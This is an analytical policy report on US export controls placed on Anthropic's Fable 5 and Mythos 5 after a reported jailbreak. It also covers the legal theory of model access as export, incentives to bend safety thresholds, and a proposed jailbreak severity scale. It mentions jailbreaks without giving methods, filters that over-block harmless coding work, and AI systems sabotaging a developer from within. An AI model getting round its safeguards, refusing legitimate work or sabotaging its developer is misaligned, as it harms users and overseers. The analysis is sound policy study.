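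The company ran these tests itself, but some outsiders agree with its reading. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

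Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment showing how it reached the opposite conclusion on 12 June.

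The evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak unlocked. Sacks has a better argument about what might have come next. Amazon needed at most three days to find a gap, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who feared that outcome had some reason to worry about a small gap, though the same reasoning would apply to any powerful model on the market.

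The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's opening position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the problem. The company says it had explicit government approval to release Fable, while an administration official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

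### Suspicions about China and a political quarrel

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report does not identify the group or explain how it might have gained access. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

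An earlier dispute concerned a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that one of the additions was a Korean firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news reports suggested the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over access by a foreign entity tied to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company promptly cut off a global telecoms firm without needing the threat. The *Post* reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

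Fear of Chinese access would explain Lutnick's choice of law better than a jailbreak does, because the regulation he cited is about military intelligence services in countries such as China. It would also explain why his second letter mentioned diversion risks. But the claim about a China-linked group comes from one unnamed person, and neither the Korean case nor the NSA's lobbying confirms it.

Other observers suspect the controls were motivated by a grudge. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic is fighting that label in court. When the export controls were imposed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. EFF, a digital rights group, thinks the controls may have been another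 attempt to punish Anthropic, and notes that rival models with similar hacking abilities faced none. Sacks and a White House official both deny any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official did complain angrily to Axios that "they screwed us", but the complaint was about Anthropic's conduct that week.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter and relied on two provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

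BIS has regularly sent such letters to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds it odd that Lutnick applied a rule about specific countries to the whole world, and notes that he did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

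It was also the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling.

| Possible object of the control | Fit with export law | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who work with the weights; ordinary users never receive them |
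| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguable, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who get such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Doubtful, because users do not see the weights, design or source code | All foreign users |

Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not single out any kind of answer, so it could cover ordinary users only under the third and weakest theory. The *Harvard Law Review* essay explains that the deemed-export rule covers only releases of technology or source code. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer but does not learn how the model works. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

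The government's best reply is that distillation may transfer some of the technology, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. It is hard to see why the chance of slow, imperfect copying should count for AI models when it does not count for other software.

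The House seems to have had similar doubts about the existing law. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill was necessary because the controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of software that runs on American servers.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had carried out the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology, and they requested the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that "is-informed" letters did not require one. On 23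 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued, arguing that using a model through the cloud is not a release and that the model is informational material. The second argument is related to EFF's free-speech objection, which draws on its 1990s campaign against export controls on encryption software.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told *Fortune* that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Both can be right, because the government has a good case for controlling model weights but a poor one for controlling every conversation with the models. Its legal position would have been stronger under entry 4E091, the control on model weights that the same administration had abandoned a year earlier.

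### Did safety thresholds or disclosures play a part?

Anthropic's framework sets no threshold for cyberattack, so officials could not have accused Fable or Mythos of crossing one. Amazon's finding was also a different kind of result from a threshold crossing, because a jailbreak test shows whether safeguards hold, not whether a model needs them. Of the four kinds of reuse, the case fits best under citing a test result, though it was Sacks and unnamed officials who cited it, not Lutnick's letter, which gave no reasons.

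An administration official came closer to stating a threshold, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The official said that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, which wanted time to strengthen the government's own defences. This tied government control to a level of model ability, but nobody defined the level or named a test for it, so another developer could not have worked out whether its next model would reach it. The four House members asked Lutnick for this information. The executive order of 2 June had given officials 60 days to develop a benchmarking process for identifying the models it covers, but that process is classified.

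Anthropic's public statements may have mattered more than its framework. The company had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Earlier in June, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) observes that the government arguably did this, based on an outside company's report, and that the essay could weaken Anthropic's position in court. Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic objected that the order did not follow the kind of transparent, fair process it wants Congress to create.

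Some critics said that Anthropic had brought the ban on itself with its warnings about AI risk. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Amodei was "reaping what he sowed". Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported a *Financial Times* count of words about risk, safety and regulation in what Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2026, including posts and articles by their chief executives. Anthropic used 5 such words per 1,000 and OpenAI used 0.6. Anthropic had written "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times, compared with 30 and 10 for OpenAI.

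The count shows that Anthropic talks about danger much more than OpenAI does, but not that this talk caused the controls. It compares only two companies, and they differed in other ways: they had different relations with the Pentagon, and Amazon reported a jailbreak of an Anthropic model that week. The words counted are also a poor measure of alarm. A company that runs a programme for fixing software will write "vulnerability" often, and a sentence that reassures readers about a risk counts the same as one that warns them. A real danger could also have led to both the warnings and the controls. If Mythos was as good at hacking as Anthropic said, security agencies had reason to worry however the company described it.

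The timing does not fit well either. Anthropic had been using this language all year, and officials approved its list of 111 organisations during that time. They imposed the controls a day after Jassy's call. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so, even though it had said little about risk.

An official citing Anthropic's warnings as a reason for the order would be better evidence, and Sacks came close to doing so. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his complaint that a company which had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon was now playing down a way to reach Mythos's abilities. But he was accusing Anthropic of inconsistency, and the reasons he gave for the order were the jailbreak and Anthropic's refusal to fix it. The warnings probably made the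 controls easier to defend in public, and may have made officials quicker to believe Amazon. This already worries some observers, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one who expects AI companies to become less open with the government.

### Dangerous in itself, or only if it adds something?

The factual dispute stems from a disagreement about what should count as dangerous. Hoefer (2026) describes two standards in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an absolute standard, the government may control a model because it has a sensitive ability, whatever other models can do. Under an added-capability standard, the government must show that the model would let an adversary do materially more than tools already available elsewhere.

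Anthropic defended itself with the second standard, and its best example is Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model. If Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws and write the same exploit, keeping foreigners away from Fable does not deny them that ability. The controls also harmed security. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), said that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it took the models from allies just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defence.

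Hoefer thinks critics underrate the absolute standard. A government cannot take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model offers something new may mean acting too late. The absolute standard is also easier to apply, because officials need to assess only one model instead of comparing it with every other. Its weakness is that almost every leading model has some sensitive ability, so officials could control whichever company they liked.

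If models improve in small steps, a regulator applying the added-capability standard might never have grounds to act, because each model may add little to the last even as the total danger grows. The standard also favours whichever company releases second, since the ability is already available by then.

In June, however, both sides made arguments about added capability. The official who spoke of the bar that Mythos set was claiming that it could do what other models could not. Anthropic agrees, and describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But the official compared the whole underlying model with its rivals, while Anthropic compared only the small part that Amazon had unlocked. Both comparisons can be correct. Which one to use depends on how likely it was that someone would soon unlock the rest, and neither side has published an estimate of that.

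Developers' thresholds would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure some kinds of misuse against baselines that leave out current AI models, which is close to the absolute standard. The Diffusion Rule came closer to comparing a model with those already available, because it exempted closed models weaker than the best published one. If BIS had applied that principle in June, it would have had to show that Fable, with the safeguards it had then, gave foreign users something that other available models did not.

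## Does the reuse change where thresholds are set and how results are worded?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their safety frameworks since early 2025, and OpenAI is rewriting its own, but none of the three has given trade policy as a reason for moving a capability threshold. The clearest sign of government influence is a separate scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with other companies after the export controls of June 2026. The scale compares a jailbroken model with other tools on the market, so the same jailbreak is rated less serious once competing tools have similar capabilities.

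### Who gains from a bent threshold

A developer that fears a licence requirement on its own model benefits from setting a threshold just above that model's capabilities, because it can then truthfully report that the model has not crossed it. If a developer has foreign competitors, it also has a reason to stress danger, since the more alarming advanced AI sounds, the stronger the case for denying those competitors chips. Anthropic has been in both positions. In May 2026 it cited Mythos Preview's hacking ability in its case for chip controls, and a month later it argued that a jailbreak of its next model had unlocked no unusual capabilities.

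Developers can also keep the threshold the same and change how they word the result. Saying that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the threshold is inconvenient for almost everyone who wants to use the test in an argument. Supporters of controls would prefer a statement that the model has crossed it, while a company expecting controls on its own products would prefer vaguer wording.

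Another option is to define danger relative to what competitors already offer. Every leading developer benefits from this, especially one that releases second, because each new model on the market makes the next one appear less dangerous.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, warned in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy, now known as Goodhart's law and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If the same holds for safety thresholds, we should expect developers to redraw them or reword results in whichever direction benefits them. A developer facing controls would raise its thresholds, soften its wording and prefer comparisons with competitors, while one hoping for limits on its rivals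 would use firmer, more alarming language.

The law predicts little distortion before officials start using the measure. The Commerce Department first restricted a model over a test result in June 2026, in a dispute about hacking. If trade policy is distorting thresholds, most changes should therefore come after that date and concern cyberattacks.

### What the developers changed

| Framework and hazard | Change between 2025 and late 2026 | Developer's reason |
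|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological weapons | The novice threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious catastrophic potential. The higher threshold used to concern help for state programmes and now concerns replacing a scarce specialist. Last revised 26 May 2026. | For the May revision, to match the threat more closely |
| Anthropic, cyberattack | No capability threshold in either year | None |
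| Anthropic, AI research | One threshold instead of two. Revised 2 April and 8 July 2026. | Earlier wording was hard to apply |
| OpenAI, all three hazards | No change since April 2025. Rewrite announced 18 August 2026. | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |
| Google DeepMind, biological weapons | Same threshold. In April 2026, a new lower "tracked" level and stronger recommended security. | To spot less extreme risks sooner, and to guard against insiders and non-state attackers |
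| Google DeepMind, cyberattack | Same threshold, with stronger recommended security from April 2026 | To guard against insiders and non-state attackers |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Same thresholds | None |

No developer has published a new cyber threshold since June 2026, so the prediction fails for cyber, where it should be easiest to confirm. OpenAI's rewrite could still change that. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, though it could have had motives both for and against writing one. If it wanted to use its framework against rivals, it could have written a threshold and announced that Mythos had crossed it, but if it feared controls on Mythos, it had good reason not to. But Anthropic had no cyber threshold in 2025 either, long before the government restricted its models over hacking.

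Google DeepMind kept the wording of its September 2025 thresholds for all three hazards and tightened the rules around them. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company post that Google updated in April 2026, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) attribute the changes to research, experience with earlier versions and expert advice. In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of the research institute GovAI welcomes the lower level for biological and similar weapons, but points out that it differs from the main threshold only in covering "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and that Google does not explain the difference.

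Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best candidate for one that has been raised. In 2025 the company had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for models that dramatically accelerated progress. Its current policy has no threshold for entry-level work, although the company concedes that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible. A separate threshold now covers part of what the lower one did. In May 2025 Anthropic explained that its main fear at the lower level was of AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and the separate threshold applies to systems that could plausibly do this.

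The July 2026 revision also made the AI research threshold harder to cross. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace. The tools would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because overall progress would be no faster than before. The company argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

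Anthropic published that revision eight days after the government lifted its export controls, but the June dispute had nothing to do with AI research. Even under the new wording, Anthropic was warning investors by November that it might imminently meet the part of the threshold about faster progress. A company about to sell shares has its own reason to be candid, since investors can sue if it understates a risk.

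The May revision looks more suspicious, but it did not spare Anthropic much work. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons two weeks before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then concluded that their shared model had crossed only the threshold for known weapons, but it added protections against both kinds anyway. Anthropic did not explain whether the new definition was easier or harder to meet. Compared with the 2025 threshold for state programmes, the current one requires more of the model, which must stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists instead of giving substantial help. But it assumes a weaker user, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs.

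A revision that closely follows or precedes a trade event is weak evidence of a link between them, because Anthropic revises its safety policy so often. It published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, never more than 43 days apart, so anything that happened in that period, including the June controls and the company's own paper on chip policy, fell within about three weeks of a revision. Anthropic was also relaxing thresholds before anyone cited its tests in a trade argument. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the danger at that level did not justify them.

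### Competition and new law

Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It now promises only what it expects to achieve regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic describes the situation as a collective action problem, because if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

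OpenAI made a similar allowance earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI could release a model posing "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would not release anything above "medium risk". OpenAI still measures help for novices against the tools of 2021, so its thresholds remain fixed, but its response to a model that crosses one can depend on what competitors have released.

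Export controls could also affect a commitment in Anthropic's policy. If the company has, or is about to have, a model above its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Chip controls that held back Chinese developers would make the commitment only slightly more likely to apply, because its competitors also include OpenAI and Google, which those controls do not slow. Even so, the effect fits Dario Amodei's argument that a lead gives time for safety.

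Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the law may give developers another reason to avoid the precision that would make their frameworks useful. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by publishing separate documents for legal compliance, which lets Anthropic define catastrophic risk more loosely in its own policy than the statute does.

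Anthropic's policy mentions export control once, in a list of reasons for redacting parts of its published risk reports. Neither that passage nor the policy's changelog connects trade rules to where a threshold is set. Google DeepMind's framework and OpenAI's announcement of its rewrite give no trade reason either. This is only modest evidence that trade policy played no part, because a company that had moved a threshold to avoid controls would be unlikely to announce it. Still, competition and law, which the developers discuss openly, are enough to explain the large changes.

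### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model did. This firmer wording came less than three months after the controls on Anthropic's models, and after an administration official had said that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government. A developer trying to avoid government attention would probably have kept the vaguer wording.

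OpenAI had better evidence by then. Astra had first scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That result was hard to interpret, because a model may have seen public test material during training, and a perfect score doesn't show how far its ability extends beyond the test. Staff then built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, Astra built an attack that could take over a computer when its browser opened a malicious page.

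The firmer wording therefore followed from stronger results, and it meant OpenAI had to delay parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI also had reasons to be candid that did not depend on export controls. It had already said that government agencies would test Astra, so understating the model's abilities would have been risky, and a reputation for unmatched skill attracts customers.

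Vague wording often comes from the tests. Once a model scores near the top of every available test, its developer can no longer show that it is safely below a threshold, and "we cannot rule it out" may be the most accurate wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds leaves open how to decide that a model has crossed one.

The definition of a threshold can also tilt the answer without any bad faith. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires a model to supply the missing expertise for a whole project, from designing the agent and validating it to formulating and spreading it. Suppose assessors think the model is 80% likely to manage each of those four stages, given that it managed the ones before. The chance that it can manage all four is:

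0.8^4 ≈ 41%

The assessors could honestly report that the model probably has not crossed the threshold, even though it would probably help with any given stage. Supporters of export controls could present the same evidence as alarming, and opponents could present it as reassuring.

### Room for judgement

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A developer could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion, so much of the weakness is avoidable.

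These scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and they involve some subjective judgement. They also predate the 2026 revisions. But they suggest that a developer under pressure would rarely need to rewrite a threshold. It could keep the word "severe" and decide that a particular model's harm would be only "significant". Comparing published versions would not reveal this, so the lack of suspicious changes in the table is weaker evidence of good conduct than it appears.

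Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, and that several measured risk relative to competitors. They warn that relative measures could let the whole industry lower its standards. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may consider whether a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already on the market when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, since its own release would then add little danger. The September 2025 version already allowed this, so Google did not introduce it in response to the June controls.

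Anthropic has put some limits on this reasoning. It is supposed to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the decision.

### A scale for jailbreaks

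Anthropic did draft one standard with government action in mind. When it announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, it said that month's events had shown the need for a consistent way to assess jailbreaks, because governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It was drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates failures of a model's safeguards rather than the model itself, so it is not a capability threshold. But it could influence whether an official treats the next jailbreak as grounds for export controls.

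A fuller draft from Anthropic grades jailbreaks on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a level. They may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes the model discover this flaw. The table shows how that prompt rates on the four criteria at two dates.

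| Criterion | Question | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Far, because no other tool can find the flaw | No further, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | On how many different targets or tasks does it work? | Zero if it finds only this flaw, more if it also finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | High if one prompt is enough | Not scored |
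| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | High if it is public, zero if a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Not scored |
| Outcome | | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model gives the same answer to the same prompt on both dates, but the rating falls because other tools have improved. In 2021, assessors might have raised the calculated level, because one of Anthropic's reasons for raising it is a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. SecurityBrief UK explains that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs.

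Anthropic compares its proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, but the two differ in how they account for time. The system's base score depends on a flaw's technical properties, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 it received in 2021, although every scanner can now find it.

Eighteen days after Amazon's June report of a jailbreak led to the shutdown of both models, Anthropic proposed a scale on which that jailbreak would probably score at or near zero, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. A developer facing controls would be expected to prefer a relative definition of danger like this one, and Anthropic itself said that the government's action prompted the proposal.

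The scale also has merits of its own. An official deciding whether to cut off a model's users should ask whether doing so would deprive attackers of anything. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is helping to write the standard, and the rule against lowering a score limits how far a developer can play down a bad result. Other developers want something similar. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, although its models had faced no export controls.

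The main weakness is that the least careful developer can set the baseline. If one company releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that makes Fable do the same may fall to CJS-0, even though attackers now have two tools instead of none. The developers' capability thresholds mostly avoid this problem by using fixed baselines, such as the tools of 2021 or a world without generative AI. A model could therefore stay above its developer's capability threshold for years while the severity scores of its jailbreaks fall, and an official who looked only at those scores would conclude that the danger was shrinking.

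Anthropic uses the same moving baseline to decide what Fable should refuse. It designed Fable's filters to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and it considers searches for flaws they can easily find low risk. Anthropic reasons that if many models can already find a flaw, defenders are better off when Fable can help them find and fix it too. As competing models improve, the range of flaws that Fable should refuse to look for will therefore shrink unless Fable also improves.

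### Stricter filters

The controls also led Anthropic to make its safeguards stricter. Before Fable's return, the company trained a classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the added limits as a response to concerns the US government had raised.

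Officials had reacted to one technique, and Anthropic trained a filter to block it. By the company's account, that technique only gave access to routine defensive work. The filter now does better on the case that officials cared about and worse at its job of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits Goodhart's law more closely than anything in the frameworks does. Programmers and security staff are worse off, since Fable passes their blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

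Some of this strictness has causes other than the controls. When Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, three days before the government acted, Fable's filters were already set to block more borderline requests than those of any earlier model. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended. Developers seem to accept more false alarms as their models become better at hacking. But a developer that has seen a product shut down worldwide over one missed jailbreak has an extra reason to block too much, because no government has ever imposed export controls on a model for refusing legitimate requests.

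## Can export law restrict the sharing of safety test results?

A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon may need a US government licence before it shows the detailed results to a foreign colleague, even one in the same office. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be discouraging tests of whether AI contributes to it. The problem is mainly with the prompts, transcripts and reports behind a test, and less with its headline score.

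### How a test produces controlled information

The Commerce Control List includes Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of influenza and the toxin ricin. The controls also cover "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use them. An unpublished method for producing any of them is controlled technology, whether a scientist or an AI model wrote it.

Testers ask models for this kind of information. They may have a model design a pathogen's genetic sequence and write the accompanying laboratory protocols, or discuss at length how to plan an attack. If the model does well, its answer may be a new controlled document. The testers' prompts and report can also contain controlled details. The engineers who then improve the model's safeguards may need to see some of this material.

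There is some evidence that models produce controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. The institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model gave answers that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The institute did not name the categories, so they may not have included biological weapons, and it did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

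### Commerce rules and State rules

The State Department controls military items under separate, stricter rules called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover chemical warfare agents and certain modified biological agents even when no military is involved. According to SIU System's *United States Munitions List (USML) Category XIV Chemicals and Biologicals Listing*, the rules apply to genetic modifications that are known or reasonably expected to make an agent more harmful in specified ways, such as by helping it persist longer in the field. Information about making Nipah virus hardier may therefore fall under the State Department's rules, while information about producing the natural virus falls under the Commerce Department's.

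The Commerce rules let companies share much of this information with allies without a licence, but the State rules require authorisation for almost any transfer of controlled technical data to a foreign person. Developers are more likely to be subject to the State rules when they test for their higher biological thresholds, because those thresholds concern novel weapons, which may well be modified pathogens.

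### Why confidential results miss the exemptions

Both sets of rules exempt public information, which covers many of the answers models give, since models learn largely from public text. But a model can also combine scattered facts into a procedure that nobody has published, and that procedure may be new controlled information. Developers look for this ability when they test whether a model can give dangerous help with weapons.

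The exemptions also depend on how someone released the information. The Commerce rules require it to be available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The State rules recognise particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of a kind that is ordinarily published. A confidential test report meets neither standard. A model's answer also doesn't become public just because the model is public, since the answer goes only to the person who asked.

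A developer could qualify some results for the Commerce exemption by publishing them, but publishing a dangerous protocol to share it with one colleague would make it available to everyone.

### One evaluation, three recipients

Suppose an American tester in San Francisco wants to share a biological evaluation with a Canadian colleague in the same office, the British government's AI Security Institute, and a South African specialist visiting the company. Neither the Canadian nor the South African is a US permanent resident. Canada and Britain, but not South Africa, belong to the Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

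| Unpublished content | Canadian colleague | British government institute | South African specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and general conclusions, without technical detail | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| How to produce natural Nipah virus | Commerce rules: no licence | Commerce rules: no licence | Commerce licence |
| How to produce ricin | Commerce licence | Commerce licence, unless an exception applies | Commerce licence |
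| How to modify a pathogen to make it more harmful | State authorisation | State authorisation | State authorisation |

The first row follows from the definition of "technology". A statement that a model scored 63% on a planning test isn't information that anyone needs to produce a virus.

Showing the file to the Canadian colleague counts as a deemed export to Canada. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons*, the technology for producing most listed pathogens needs no licence for Australia Group members such as Canada. Two toxins are exceptions and need a licence for every country. The bureau's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) identifies them as ricin and saxitoxin. Details of a modified pathogen would need State Department authorisation, because its exemption for Canada excludes biological agents.

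The Commerce rules treat Britain like Canada, but the British institute, as a government body, might qualify for a licence exception if it used the test results for official purposes. The exception lets companies share controlled technology with foreign agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation.

Under the State rules, the tester would need authorisation to send the institute details of a modified pathogen. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule from that December, finalised an exemption for defence trade with Britain and Australia and confirmed that it extends to British national government agencies. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* excludes the chemical and biological agents and the technical data directly related to them from that exemption.

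The wait for an export authorisation may be shorter than critics suggest. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a first authorisation from either department can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish evaluations in weeks. The State Department reports an average of 16.6 days for British and Australian requests that fell outside the exemption because they involved technology on the exclusion list. At that pace, a tester who had three weeks and applied on the first day would have about four days left. But the average covers every kind of excluded technology, and requests about biological weapons could take longer. Applications for exports to Canada also qualify for faster processing, but the department describes this as a benefit for parties in Canada, so it may not help a Canadian in San Francisco.

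The South African specialist would need a Commerce licence even for the Nipah method. BIS reviews such applications case by case and refuses them if the transfer would make "a material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. The factors it considers include the stated purpose, the country's record and the risk of diversion. An application to test safeguards should have a reasonable chance of approval, but the developer would have to apply before sharing the file.

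A chemical weapons test would also fall partly under Commerce rules and partly under State rules. The Commerce rules cover methods for producing listed precursor chemicals and let companies share those methods with Australia Group members. The State rules cover the warfare agents themselves.

Both departments can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people or organisations, so a developer that plans ahead doesn't need a new licence for every test with a regular partner. These authorisations are least useful when a model shows an unexpected ability and the developer urgently wants advice from someone it has never worked with.

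### OpenAI's request for a general authorisation

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". In the submission, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), proposed that BIS and the State Department's export office either give general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety work, or confirm that companies did not need authorisation. OpenAI wanted to work with vetted people without first going through "a lengthy license approval process".

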